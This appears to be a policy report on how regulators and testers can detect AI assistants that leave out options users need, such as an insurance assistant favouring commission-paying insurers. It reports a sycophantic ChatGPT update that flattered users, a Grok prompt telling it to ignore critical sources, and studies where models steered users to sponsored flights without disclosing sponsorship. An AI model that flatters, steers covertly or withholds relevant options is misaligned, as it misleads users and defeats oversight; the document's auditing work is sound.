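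It would be hard to persuade a court to order a company to pay £1 million over a £50 loss. The US Supreme Court considered a similar mismatch in *BMW v. Gore* (1996), which also concerned an omission. BMW had sold a car as new without telling the buyer it had been repainted, and he found out only when he took it to a specialist to have its finish improved. The jury put his loss at $4,000, and the state's highest court allowed punitive damages of $2 million, 500 times the harm. The Supreme Court struck the award down. It set no exact limit, but the factors it told courts to weigh include how reprehensible the conduct was and how far the award exceeds the harm. In the homeowner's case, the payment required under the rule would be 20,000 times the harm.

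Apart from legal tradition, this reluctance has a reason in fairness, because the rule makes a company that happens to be caught pay for all the times nobody caught it. If a bug dropped the fourth policy, an honest company would face the same £1 million penalty as one that designed its assistant to favour sponsors. Reserving the large penalty for deliberate steering would require the authority to prove intent from evidence that the company holds. A company facing a huge penalty will also spend more on its defence, and a judge may want stronger proof before imposing one. Both make a sanction less likely, so p falls and the required penalty rises again. Large damages can raise p by giving lawyers a reason to look for cases, but the lawyers would still need a client who had noticed something.

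A regulator might do better to treat the ten complaints as evidence of a single practice. It could demand the company's records, identify all 200,000 users and order refunds for them. The relevant p is then the chance that the ten complaints lead to a successful investigation. If that chance is one in two, the total penalty, including refunds, must be £20 million for the expected penalty to equal the harm. If it is one in twenty, the total must be £200 million.

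A penalty of that size may not be available. The law may cap fines at a fixed sum or a share of turnover, and a company can't pay more than it owns. If the company running the assistant is worth £20 million and has a one in twenty chance of being sanctioned, it expects to lose at most £1 million, however large a fine the law allows. If the omission brings in more than £5 of commission per user, it is profitable despite the risk. Raising the chance of a sanction to one in two would raise the expected loss to £10 million without changing the law on fines.

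The rule also requires a value for p. An authority that only receives complaints can't calculate p because it doesn't know how many other people had the same experience and said nothing.

### When few complaints look like few problems

An authority has to decide which companies to investigate, and complaints are often the most convenient guide. In the example, the company that quoted a false price would attract 600 times as many complaints as the company that left out the policy, even though both did the same amount of harm. An authority that ranked companies by complaints would put them at opposite ends of the list.

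Raval found a distortion of this sort in American fraud data. In 2015, complaint rates were only slightly higher in heavily Black communities than in communities with few Black residents. After he adjusted for how likely victims in each area were to complain, the estimated victimisation rate in heavily Black communities was more than three times as high. The gap in complaining persisted when people had lost thousands of dollars and presumably knew it, so he doubts that missing information explains it and thinks lower social trust is more likely. Officials who relied on the raw figures would have sent too little help to the places that most needed it.

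Raval's solution was to give more weight to complaints from areas where victims tend to stay silent. A complaint from a majority-Black area would count for about twice as much as one from a typical area. He could calculate these weights because he had the companies' lists of victims, but nobody has a comparable list for misleading omissions. Weighting also can't help if an omission produces no complaints at all.

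Even for ordinary fraud, estimates that account for unreported cases are very uncertain. The FTC (2025) estimated that older adults lost between $10.1 billion and $81.5 billion to fraud in 2024, depending on the method. The range is this wide even though the agency has studied the problem for years with the help of a national complaints database.

AI companies can misread their own feedback too. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward signal. Training therefore made the model more likely to write the kind of response that users rated highly. OpenAI thinks this probably made the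 sycophancy worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

Ratings also influenced the decision to release the update. OpenAI gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product, and they seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no test in the release process specifically tracked sycophancy. OpenAI released the update based on the users' positive response, which it later called the wrong decision.

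OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday, and by Sunday it was clear, partly from user feedback, that something was wrong. The company began to withdraw it on Monday. Users could see the flattering tone, and once enough people were using the model, some objected. But the episode shows that users can give good ratings to an answer that serves them badly, even when the fault is visible. They would have less reason to mark down an answer whose only fault is that it leaves out a policy.

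Relying on complaints might also encourage omissions. Suppose users complain that an assistant often makes mistakes about flood cover in insurance policies. The company could buy better data, or it could have the assistant stop mentioning flood cover. Either would stop the complaints, and the second is cheaper. Sometimes it is also the responsible choice, since a company shouldn't publish details it can't get right. But a homeowner whose street floods would be no better off, and she wouldn't know there was anything to complain about.

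For now this is a prediction based on incentives, and no one has shown AI companies doing it. Related evidence makes it plausible. In the disclosure game by Jin and colleagues, senders withheld more when they expected receivers to be trusting. ICLE, on the opposite side of the policy debate, warns that an overbroad approach to deception may lead AI providers to offer consumers less information. In the sycophancy update, a model shifted towards answers that users rate highly without anyone intending it. A direct test of the prediction would need to compare what an assistant leaves out before and after the company comes under pressure over its errors.

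### Whether users can punish a company by leaving

A company may worry more about losing customers than about regulators. ICLE argues that AI providers that repeatedly fail to satisfy users risk losing them to competing chatbots, and that users can compare systems, test claims of accuracy and switch. If this works, it has advantages over any complaint system. Users don't have to prove anything or find the right authority, and the company loses business immediately.

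ICLE's example is Google's chatbot, which produced ideologically charged false outputs in early 2024. After heavy public criticism, Google quickly revised the product and stopped it from generating images of people. The episode is good evidence that an AI company can respond to public pressure faster than a regulator could open a case. But the outputs were pictures, so anyone who saw one could judge it, save it and show it to others. The pressure also came from public criticism, so the example offers little evidence about users quietly switching to a rival.

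Customers switch when they are dissatisfied, and the homeowner is satisfied. She might still benefit if better-informed customers switched. In a supermarket, shoppers who compare prices protect those who don't, because the shop charges everyone the same. But an assistant writes a separate answer for each user, so a company could in principle give a fuller list to people whose questions suggest that they know the market. Even if it doesn't, well-informed users tend to ask more specific questions and probably get more complete answers, so their satisfaction is weak evidence of the quality of the answers other people receive.

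Competition for satisfied users might even make omissions more common. If two assistants each cover only half the insurers, users may prefer the one that doesn't say so. After all, OpenAI's test users liked the sycophantic model. The competition ICLE describes would improve whatever users can judge, such as speed, tone and obvious mistakes. It would improve completeness more if someone published reliable comparisons of what each assistant leaves out.

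The FTC can act against unfair practices as well as deceptive ones, but to prove unfairness it must show, among other things, that consumers could not reasonably have avoided the injury. ICLE says that competition gives people meaningful ways to avoid services they regard as inaccurate or slanted. That seems right for a chatbot with an obvious slant, but a user can't avoid an omission she doesn't know about. On this element, the FTC therefore seems to have a stronger case against an unnoticed omission than against a visible error. ICLE's First Amendment objection would remain, and it may be harder to overcome.

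### Fire alarms and police patrols

Governments rely heavily on complaints despite these weaknesses. In 1984 the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz offered an explanation in a paper on how the US Congress supervises government agencies. They distinguished "police patrols", in which legislators check a sample of agencies' actions for violations, from "fire alarms", in which legislators set up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups challenge agency decisions and seek help.

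McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators have good reasons to prefer fire alarms. With patrols, legislators spend a lot of time on decisions that nobody objects to, and because they look only at a sample, they can miss the ones that matter most to voters. With fire alarms, citizens and interest groups do much of the watching at their own expense, so legislators can concentrate on real grievances and take credit for resolving them.

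They were writing about the supervision of agencies, but a consumer regulator with a small budget faces much the same choice. A fire alarm is clearly better for catching the false insurance price. The 6,000 complaints cost the regulator little to collect, and many would include a copy of the bill. Inspectors checking prices at random might take months to find the same fault.

Complaints can also reveal problems nobody thought to look for. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, so its own checks would have kept missing it. Users still noticed that the model's behaviour was strange. A regulator that replaced complaints with inspections would find only the faults its inspectors already knew to look for.

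The preference for fire alarms is sound when people can tell they have been harmed, know whom to call and care enough to do it. People are less likely to care enough when their losses are small, as Raval's figures suggest, but the regulator can compensate by making complaints easier and taking even a handful of them seriously. Neither measure helps when the victims notice nothing. McCubbins and Schwartz allowed for alarms raised by interest groups as well as by victims. The fourth insurer or a consumer group might report the missing policy if it had a reason to check and an authority that would listen.

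If users don't report a problem, someone else has to look for it. Felstiner and colleagues point out that researchers could identify house buyers with unfair loan contracts by reading the loan documents, without asking the buyers. An inspector with a list of the policies on sale could check an assistant's answers in much the same way. Thousands of people already report faults such as wrong prices, so a regulator with limited staff would do better to leave those to the complaints desk and have its inspectors look for the omissions that users are least likely to notice.

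## Telling users that something was left out

If the homeowner learned that the assistant had left out a policy, she could report the omission much as she would report a false price, and a regulator could keep relying on complaints. She might learn of it from a general warning about the assistant, from a notice about that policy, or by asking the assistant the right question.

### The FTC's proposal on undisclosed aims

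On 1 July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on what it calls the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. President Trump had ordered the statement in December 2025 to address state laws that require companies to alter the "truthful outputs" of their models. The comment period closed on 31 July, and at the end of August the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, still listed the statement as a proposal.

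The FTC argues that AI companies have sold their systems as tools for solving problems and have therefore promised, explicitly or by implication, the best output the technology allows. Users will assume that a system is pursuing their objectives unless the company tells them otherwise. According to Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, the FTC considers deliberately steering outputs away from those objectives likely to be deceptive, whatever the company's motive. The proposal does not target honest mistakes; Inside Privacy (2026), a law firm's blog, notes that the FTC distinguishes steering from "hallucinations", the inaccuracies that result from the limits of the technology.

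Most of the FTC's examples are political, but a hidden preference for insurers that pay commission seems to fit its theory too. The homeowner wanted a good policy for her street, but the company also designed the assistant to earn commissions. The theory wouldn't apply if a bug had dropped the fourth policy. A short list isn't suspect in itself. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* quotes the FTC as accepting that users may expect a chatbot to balance accuracy against succinctness, clarity and relevance.

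A company can avoid the charge by disclosing its aim, but the FTC wants more than a line in the terms of service. National Law Review's *FTC Issues Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Output Steering* (2026) explains that the disclosure must dispel the idea that the system is meant to give the best possible answer. Showing it once and then moving it to the fine print is unlikely to be enough. The more an aim would surprise users, the more prominent and persistent the disclosure has to be.

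### Objections to the proposal

Some of the fiercest criticism of the proposal came from groups that usually want stronger consumer protection. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF argue in *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026) that the First Amendment protects the choices behind an AI system. They say there is no neutral model for a developer to distort, because a model that has only had its first training on text isn't much use until people decide how it should answer questions. They compare the proposal to an agency telling newspapers to change their editorial practices or print a disclaimer. The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties organisation, compares developers' rules for their models to social media platforms' moderation policies, which the Supreme Court has treated as expression.

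This objection is much weaker for a list of insurance policies. US courts generally let the government require businesses to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information, and it is a fact that three insurers pay commission. The three groups themselves accept that ordinary deception law may apply to a company that says its product does one thing while secretly designing it to do another.

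Critics also fear that the FTC would become a judge of truth. The three groups point out that a future commission could use the same power against a model's treatment of climate science or vaccine safety. Zweifel-Keegan asks how accuracy would be measured. An accurate model might be one that faithfully reflects its training data, or one whose training data reflect the world. The best reply is that in a deception case the FTC can compare a company's design with its promises, without an official version of the truth. An email telling staff to exclude insurers that pay no commission would be strong evidence in the homeowner's case. But one of the FTC's own examples is a model trained to correct "historical injustices" in the facts, and in that case somebody would have to decide what the undistorted answer was.

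ICLE doubts that the companies made the promise, quoting OpenAI's statement that accuracy "will never reach 100%" and DeepSeek's warning that outputs may contain "errors or omissions". Public Knowledge and its partners add that the FTC cites no survey, study or complaint data to show what consumers expect, and that the companies advertise different things. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has offered "unfiltered answers", while Anthropic has described Claude as safe as well as accurate.

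However, a warning about mistakes does not cover steering. The homeowner may know that her assistant sometimes gets a price wrong and still have no idea that it favours certain insurers. A group of State Attorneys General (2026), who enforce consumer law in their own states, agree with the FTC that consumers rely on AI companies' public statements. The lack of a survey is a real weakness, which the FTC could fix by commissioning one. The lack of complaint data matters much less, since people wouldn't complain about steering they don't notice.

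The last dispute is over state anti-discrimination laws. From January 2027, a Colorado law will cover automated systems that materially influence decisions in fields such as employment, housing, lending and insurance. The FTC predicts that companies might make these systems less accurate to avoid liability under the law, and then hide the change. It suggests that federal law overrides state laws that conflict with it in this way.

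The ACLU answers that discrimination in hiring or lending is conduct rather than speech, and that consumers may reasonably expect an AI tool to obey the law. It also disputes that a system is more accurate without such rules, citing a LinkedIn algorithm that promoted male candidates over female ones because the men searched for jobs more aggressively, not because they were better qualified. EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) add that only Congress can override state AI laws, and that it has so far declined to. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that Colorado's law would violate developers' right to free speech.

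The critics have the better case on whether federal law overrides Colorado's. ICLE, which favours uniform national rules, knows of no relevant state AI law that makes it impossible to obey the FTC Act as well. Steptoe suggests that a company could satisfy both by prominently disclosing that its system puts compliance with state law ahead of accuracy. These objections wouldn't apply to a narrower principle, that a company can't use a state law as an excuse for deceiving its customers. ICLE thinks this may be all the FTC means, and Public Knowledge and its partners don't dispute it.

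### What a general warning can do

If the insurance service complies and puts "We favour insurers that pay us commission" above every list, the homeowner has a reason to call a broker, which is an improvement. But she still doesn't know whether commissions changed her own list, or which policy to look for. Many people would also overlook the sentence or forget it. In the eBook experiment by Salvi and colleagues, even participants who had received a warning and saw labels throughout were poor at detection.

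The warning may also weaken her grounds for complaint. Once the company has clearly disclosed its commissions, it is no longer deceiving her, so if she misses the warning and overpays by £50, she probably has no case. That may be fair, but it means disclosure can reduce complaints without reducing the loss.

Companies might also protect themselves with warnings too vague to help anyone. Suppose one assistant in ten favours its sponsors. A warning on that assistant alone would identify it, but if all ten carry a warning that they "may prioritise other objectives", a user who reads it still thinks there is a one in ten chance that hers favours sponsors. Public Knowledge and its partners expect the FTC's standard to produce this sort of excessive caution, because no developer could be confident of meeting it.

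After a 2014 ruling by the EU's highest court let people ask search engines to drop some results about them, Google put a notice on European searches for most names, whether or not it had removed anything. It did this because a notice that appeared only after a removal would have exposed the people who had asked for one. But as a result, readers who saw the notice couldn't tell whether anything was missing.

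A company that wants to hide its commissions won't post a warning. Under the proposal, its silence could be a violation, but the FTC doesn't explain how anyone would find out. In its press release, the FTC (2026) asked businesses and consumers for their "experiences and concerns" about the subversion of AI systems, but the homeowner has no such experience to describe.

The FTC's examples don't help much either. According to the law firm BCLP, in *Ctrl + Alt + Deceive?* (2026), all but one are hypothetical. The exception is a case against a company that made misleading claims about its AI tool's ability to replace human customer service staff. A business that buys such a tool will soon find out if it can't do the job, whereas a homeowner can use a biased insurance assistant for years and remain satisfied. BCLP notes that the FTC could have used stronger measures than a policy statement, including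 compulsory requests for information. The FTC could use such requests to obtain the contracts between the insurance service and the three insurers, provided it had some reason to ask for them.

### Notices about a particular omission

Article 17 of the European Union's Digital Services Act already requires a more specific kind of notice. When a company that hosts other people's content removes or demotes a post, or suspends an account, because it considers the content illegal or against its terms, it must state the facts behind the decision, the legal or contractual ground, any use of automation, and how to challenge the decision.

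Danny Mekić, a Dutch doctoral researcher, relied on this rule in a case against X. In October 2023, after he posted about a proposed EU law on child sexual abuse material, X made his account harder to find without telling him. He learned of the restriction when others told him they could no longer find his account or see his replies. In July 2024 the Amsterdam District Court ruled that X had failed to give him the reasons Article 17 requires.

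Mekić was much better placed to notice the problem than people who might have read his posts. He knew exactly which posts they should have been able to see, yet he still needed someone to tell him. Someone searching X for criticism of the proposed law would have found other posts and had no reason to think that his were missing. Even if X had fully complied with Article 17, it would have had to inform Mekić but would not have had to inform his readers.

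For AI answers, the equivalent would be a notice to the fourth insurer. Article 17 probably doesn't require one, because the assistant writes its own answer rather than restricting something the insurer posted, and the insurer broke no rule. A new law could require one, but it would need limits. If the assistant lists three of the 40 policies on the market to each of 200,000 users, a notice for every omission would mean 7.4 million notices, most of them about reasonable selections.

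It would be more practical to require a notice only when a company has a rule that excludes somebody altogether. The fourth insurer would receive a single message saying that the service doesn't list insurers that pay no commission. The insurer would then have a motive to complain and a document to attach. This wouldn't catch omissions caused by bugs or training, because the company may not know about them. A dishonest company might also send nothing, as X sent nothing to Mekić.

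Readers can also receive specific notices. When Google removes a search result after a copyright complaint, it can place a note on the results page with a link to a copy of the complaint in Lumen, a public database. The reader learns that something is missing from that page and can find out roughly what it was. Google can do this because it decided on each removal separately and kept a record. An assistant that never considered the fourth policy has no such record. If the company excluded the policy on purpose, an honest note would reveal the cheaper option it meant to keep from users.

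### Asking the assistant

If nobody volunteers the information, the homeowner can ask the assistant whether a day of her own research would change her mind. This method, called truthfulness amplification, comes from Evans and colleagues.

She can ask this question without knowing what is missing. To ask whether a cheaper policy covers floods, she must already suspect that such a policy exists. A question about a day's research covers price, flood terms, missing insurers and anything else she might discover. It also excludes omissions that wouldn't change her mind, which don't matter much to her.

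If the assistant answers yes, she knows to keep looking. If it has information about the fourth policy but answers no, an adjudicator has a false statement to assess. If it avoids the question, she can at least see that it did. The economists' argument that buyers should treat silence as bad news applies better here than it did to the original list, because she now knows which question the assistant didn't answer.

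Most users won't think to ask, but the few who do might be enough to alert an authority. In the earlier example, 200 of the 200,000 users noticed the missing policy and 10 complained. If 1% of users asked the question out of habit and received truthful answers, 2,000 would learn that something was missing, and at the same 5% complaint rate, 100 would complain. An app could also ask the question automatically whenever someone is about to buy something, so that users wouldn't have to suspect an omission themselves.

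The answers may not be reliable, though. An assistant that never had access to the fourth insurer's prices might sincerely predict that more research would change nothing. An operator could instruct it to reassure anyone who asks, or the company could train it to always recommend independent research, which is sensible advice but wouldn't help the homeowner tell a good list from a bad one.

Even a dishonest answer can be hard to prove false, because it is a prediction. Suppose the assistant tells a user there is only a 10% chance that a day's research would change her mind. If she does the research and changes her mind, the estimate may still have been right. To test it, an evaluator would need to do the research for perhaps 100 users who had received the same answer. If 40 of them would have changed their minds, the assistant's reassurances are unreliable. But this takes much more work than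 checking a single false statement, and no single user could do it.

### Reading the assistant's instructions

In February 2025, users discovered that the system prompt for Grok, xAI's chatbot, included an instruction to ignore all sources that said Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. A system prompt is the text a company gives a model before a conversation begins. xAI had not tried to keep Grok's prompt secret, so users could get the chatbot to show it to them. One of the company's senior engineers said an employee had added the instruction without asking for approval, and xAI removed it.

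Public Knowledge and its partners list other episodes involving Grok, including one in which it repeatedly brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects and another in which it praised Musk unrealistically. Those answers were strange enough for ordinary users to notice, unlike an answer that merely leaves out some critical sources. The instruction was much better evidence than any single answer could be, because it identified what Grok was supposed to leave out and showed that the omission was deliberate.

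The three groups suggest that a law requiring companies to disclose commercial models' system prompts might survive a First Amendment challenge. The text already exists, so the company wouldn't have to profess a belief or describe its own values. They cite a 2026 study in which 89% of participants supported some transparency about system prompts.

Publication also has an advantage over warnings and notices because most users don't have to read anything. Many people's conversations begin with the same instructions, so a journalist or a rival insurer who finds a suspicious line can alert everyone, including the homeowner, even if she has never heard of a system prompt.

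But her insurance service could publish its entire prompt and still hide the commissions. The prompt might tell the assistant to recommend suitable home insurance from the company's database, which contains only insurers that pay commissions. Or the company could train the model to prefer those insurers by rewarding it whenever it recommends one. The preference would then be in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, which nobody can read like an instruction. OpenAI's sycophantic update showed that training can change a model's behaviour in ways its developer never put into words.

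If the insurance service has built its assistant on another company's model, the homeowner would learn nothing about commissions from that company's published prompt, because the service adds its own instructions separately. Someone with access to the service's systems would also have to confirm that the prompt the service publishes is the one in use.

A publication rule would still be useful against careless companies and against employees who add a line to the prompt without permission. But a company determined to favour its sponsors could move the preference out of the prompt and into the training or the database. Outsiders would then have to collect enough answers to see which insurers are repeatedly left out.

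## How to test for an omission nobody has reported

Housing researchers in the United States have been looking for unreported omissions since the 1970s. A rental agent can discriminate against someone by telling her about two apartments and not mentioning a third. Like the homeowner who was told about three real policies, she has heard nothing that gives her a reason to complain. But researchers can discover the third apartment by sending someone else to the same agent.

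### Paired tests in housing

A paired test consists of two requests that differ in one respect only, and testers use it to see whether the answers differ in what they include. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) has sponsored a national study of this kind about once a decade since 1977. Turner, Santos and colleagues (2013), in *Housing Discrimination Against Racial and Ethnic Minorities 2012*, report the results of the fourth, which involved more than 8,000 tests in 28 metropolitan areas. Each test followed the same steps:

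- The researchers picked a recently advertised home or apartment at random.
- They sent two trained testers of the same gender and similar age to ask about it. One was white and the other was black, Hispanic or Asian, and both had invented finances that clearly qualified them for the home.
- Each tester tried to make an appointment, asked in person what was available, and then asked to see it.
- Each tester separately recorded every home the agent mentioned or showed.

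Agents rarely refused to meet the minority testers and usually told them about at least one home. But they mentioned and showed fewer homes to most of these groups than to equally qualified white testers:

| Testers | Fewer homes mentioned | Fewer homes shown |
|---|---|---|
| Black renters | 11.4% | 4.2% |
| Hispanic renters | 12.5% | 7.5% |
| Asian renters | 9.8% | 6.6% |
| Black buyers | 17.0% | 17.7% |
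| Asian buyers | 15.5% | 18.8% |

The researchers found no statistically significant difference for Hispanic buyers. Agents told black renters about one fewer apartment for every five visits, a gap that a renter making her own visits could hardly notice.

A single pair of testers proves little. In one test, an agent showed the white tester a two-bedroom and a one-bedroom apartment. The Hispanic tester arrived at the same office two hours later and heard that nothing was available. Both apartments could have been rented in between, but that explanation would be less likely if Hispanic testers kept getting the same answer.

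Chance also affects the totals. In about half of the in-person rental visits, the agent told one tester about more units than the other, and sometimes the minority tester heard about more. Turner and colleagues therefore take the share of tests that favoured the white tester and subtract the share that favoured the minority tester. If those shares were 30% and 20%, the net measure would be 10 percentage points. They call this a conservative estimate because it may also subtract some genuine discrimination against white testers.

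Comparatively few people complain about housing discrimination. The *2025 Fair Housing Trends Report* (Akinwumi et al., 2025) counted 32,321 complaints nationwide in 2024. Of these, 5,034 involved race and more than half involved disability. This may be partly because a tenant who is refused a ramp knows about the refusal. Only 27 complaints concerned homeowners' insurance, where discrimination is hard to identify because it is rarely overt, according to the report. The National Fair Housing Alliance, the advocacy group that published these figures, claims that millions of illegal incidents occur each year. The paired tests can't confirm this because they measure how agents treat testers, not how many real renters face discrimination.

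Even people who think they have noticed discrimination seldom act on it. *Do We Know More Now?* (Abravanel, 2006) reports a national survey in which about 8% of adults described an experience that the Fair Housing Act might plausibly cover. Four in five of them had done nothing about it, and many thought a complaint wouldn't help. The 8% wouldn't include a renter who never heard about the third apartment, because that renter wouldn't know there was anything to describe.

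Turner and colleagues conclude that enforcement should not rely mainly on individual complaints, because victims find these forms of discrimination very hard to detect. In HUD's *Racial and Ethnic Minorities Face More Subtle Housing Discrimination* (2013), the press release that accompanied the study, Turner called for proactive testing, especially in the sales market, where the gaps were larger. The study also explains that researchers spread their tests over a whole market and follow a rigid script, while investigators building a case can send several pairs of testers to one agent and adapt to what happens. In some cases, the testers themselves can sue.

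Across the four studies, the discrimination that victims are most likely to notice has fallen further than the discrimination they can't see. In 1977, agents often told black renters that an advertised apartment was unavailable when a white renter could have it. This had become much rarer by 1989 and has continued to decline. The gap in the number of homes agents show to black and white buyers has changed much less. Complaints may have helped to cause this pattern, though attitudes also changed over the same period, and Turner and colleagues caution that changes in method prevent precise comparisons between the studies.

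### Paired tests on an assistant

Paired tests are much cheaper to run on an assistant. A script can send thousands of pairs overnight, and two messages can be identical except for one phrase, which is more than anyone can say of two human testers. To test the homeowner's assistant, an investigator could proceed as follows:

1. Write a question that real users ask, such as which home insurance suits a street that floods.
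2. Make a copy that changes one thing about the user, the language or the sponsor.
3. Send both versions many times, from separate new accounts, at about the same time and in random order.
4. Record every insurer that each answer names, and count how often the fourth insurer appears under each version.

The investigator also needs to send pairs of identical prompts to measure how much the lists vary by chance. If the two lists differ on the fourth insurer in 20% of identical pairs, and in 21% of pairs where one user says she is 35 and the other says she is 75, then age probably has little effect.

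A difference between answers may also have a good explanation. Some insurers don't accept customers over 75, so an assistant helps the older user by leaving those insurers off her list. If the investigator asks the question in English and in Spanish, the assistant might reasonably favour insurers that publish their terms in Spanish when it answers in Spanish. The investigator has to check that the missing insurer would have suited both users.

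Testing for the effect of commissions is harder, because only the company can change who pays them in the real product. Researchers avoid this problem by writing the instructions themselves. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, did this in the flight experiment described earlier. A program chose the three sponsoring airlines at random, so an airline's reputation can't explain why it does better when it is a sponsor. *Just Ask for a Table* repeats the experiment with ten newer open models, which on average recommended the more expensive, sponsored flight in 46.9% of runs. This is not an omission rate, because a model can recommend that flight and still mention the cheaper one. Testers could measure omissions with the same set-up by counting how often the answer leaves out the cheaper flight.

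These experiments test the researchers' own copy of an assistant. The results show what a model will do under such instructions, but not whether any particular company gives them. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) recommends that anyone who tests a copy also question the real chatbot by hand, at least on a small scale, to confirm that the two behave alike. For example, Khan Academy says its tutoring chatbot uses a calculator for numerical problems, so a copy without one could make mistakes that the real chatbot doesn't.

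*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) cites earlier work in which the same prompt could get one response from a bare model and another from that model in real users' ChatGPT or Gemini sessions, because the products personalise their answers. An investigator who uses only new accounts would miss an omission that depends on a user's history.

Testers should also record the questions that the assistant asks. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes how a shopping assistant could steer a user without altering its final ranking, by asking about a feature on which the sponsored product excels and never about one she values more. The recommender can then follow her answers faithfully, with no information about sponsors, and still choose the wrong product. The paper explores this with simulated shoppers and makes no claim about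 how much real ones lose. An insurance assistant might similarly ask about jewellery and never about floods, and a tester who mentions floods in her first message would not discover this. Some tests should therefore start with a vague request.

A larger limitation of paired tests is that they can't detect an omission that occurs in both halves of a pair. If the assistant leaves the fourth insurer out of every list, the test will show no difference.

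### Checking answers against a reference list

To find an omission that affects everybody, testers need a reference list, fixed before the test, of the facts or options a complete answer should contain. For the homeowner's question, someone who knows the market might list the five policies with the best combination of price and flood cover at her address on a given date. Testers then collect 200 answers to versions of her question and check which of the five policies each answer mentions.

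That gives 1,000 chances to leave something out. If the answers miss a listed policy 240 times, the omission rate is 24%. But two very different assistants could have this same average. One might drop each of the five policies about a quarter of the time because it keeps its lists short and varies them. Another might leave out the fourth insurer's policy in all 200 answers and the other four policies only 40 times in total. The second pattern is much more suspicious, so testers should report the rate for each item as well as the average.

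A reference list can contain a single item, such as the fact that a flight is sponsored. In a second flight experiment, the user asked to book with an airline that was not a sponsor, and the researchers checked whether the model tried to interest her in a sponsored flight instead. According to *Just Ask for a Table*, the ten open models did so in 42% of runs, and in about 72% of those cases they did not clearly disclose the sponsorship. For two OpenAI models, the equivalent figures were 45% and 69%. Sponsorship suits such a list because few people would dispute that a complete answer should mention it.

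Longer lists cause more disputes, because whoever writes the list decides what counts as an omission. The fourth insurer would put its own policy on the list. The company that runs the assistant would prefer a short list of well-known insurers that the assistant already names. Both may be honest and still disagree about whether a cheap policy with a slow claims department belongs among the best five. For the open-ended requests that Sayyed describes, two fair-minded experts could write lists with almost nothing in common.

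Two people with no stake in the result can separately list what an answer should include, and testers can score only the items that appear on both lists. Testers can let the company object to items before collecting any answers, when nobody knows whom an objection will help. They can also keep some questions unpublished, so that the company can't fix only the answers it expects them to check.

Even an agreed item may not matter to users. Testers can measure this by showing half of the homeowners in a group the assistant's original three policies, and the other half the same list with the fourth policy added. If a third of the second group choose the fourth policy, leaving it out could change a decision, but if almost nobody chooses it, the omission is probably harmless.

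### Sampling what the system discarded

Lawyers have a similar problem when one side in a lawsuit must hand over every relevant document. Software sorts the documents, and lawyers then read a random sample of the discarded ones to estimate how many relevant documents the software missed.

Suppose an insurance assistant picks three policies from a market of 40 for each of about 2,700 homeowners. It shows roughly 8,000 policies in total and discards roughly 100,000. For simplicity, assume everything it showed was suitable. An investigator draws 1,000 of the discarded policies at random, compares each with what that homeowner asked for, and finds 20 that the homeowner should have seen. That is 2% of the sample, and 2% of 100,000 is 2,000 missed policies. The assistant therefore found 8,000 of the 10,000 relevant policies, or 80%.

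The estimate is fairly rough. A sample with 20 relevant policies is consistent with a true rate of about 1.2% to 3.1%, so the assistant may have missed between 1,200 and 3,100 relevant policies and found between 72% and 87% of them. A larger sample would narrow the range.

The investigator may learn more from the 20 policies than from the percentage. If insurers that pay no commission account for half of the discarded pile but 18 of these 20 policies, she has good reason to ask the company about commissions. This method also depends less on a list written in advance. Because she judges actual policies against actual requests, she can find a good policy that nobody would have thought to list. But people still have to agree on what makes a policy relevant.

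The main difficulty is access. Only the company has logs of the policies its assistant considered and rejected, and an outsider normally needs the company's consent or a legal power to see them. Even with access, an outsider won't find the fourth insurer's policies in the logs if the company never loaded them, because the assistant could not have considered them.

Summaries are easier to check, because whatever they leave out is still in the original document. Anyone with a copy of a loan agreement can find the sentences that a summary left out and ask whether any of them would matter to the borrower. This could reveal that the summary doesn't mention a fee for early repayment.

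### How many answers to check

Testers who check only a few answers will probably miss a rare omission. If an assistant leaves something out of a share r of its answers, the chance that n independent answers all look fine is (1 − r) multiplied by itself n times. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one omission, testers need to get that down to 5%, which requires

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − r)

where ln is the natural logarithm. For small rates, this comes to about 3 divided by r. An omission in 1% of answers takes 299 answers to find with 95% probability, and one in 0.1% of answers takes 2,995.

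The formula assumes that testers recognise every omission they come across. If they, or the software they use, catch only a share s, then r × s replaces r:

| Answers with the omission | Share of omissions the grader catches | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 299 |
| 1% | 70% | 427 |
| 1% | 50% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 100% | 2,995 |
| 0.1% | 50% | 5,990 |

False alarms can be a bigger nuisance. If 0.1% of answers have an omission, a set of 2,995 will contain about three. A grader that wrongly flags 1% of complete answers will add about 30 false alarms, and a person will have to read every flagged answer to find the real omissions.

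An omission aimed at a small group is the hardest to find by random sampling. Suppose 1% of users live on streets that flood, and the assistant leaves the fourth policy out of 10% of its answers to them. That is 0.1% of all answers, so testers who sample from everybody's questions need 2,995 of them for a 95% chance of seeing the omission at least once. Testers who ask only about streets that flood need 29. But they have to guess the right group, and even a few complaints can help them do that. If two come from the same flood-prone street, testers know where to start.

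Finding one omission may not be enough. If commissions reduce the share of answers that name an insurer from 70% to 40%, as in the earlier example, testers have to compare the two rates. Testing about 40 answers with the commission and 40 without would detect a drop of that size four times out of five, at the usual 5% significance threshold. If the share fell only to 65%, they would need roughly 1,400 of each. A company that steers users only slightly is therefore much more expensive to catch, although with millions of users it could still earn a good deal from the steering.

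These figures hold only if the answers are independent. Sending one question 299 times shows how often the assistant fails on that question, but little about how often it fails on the questions other people ask.

### Using an AI to grade the answers

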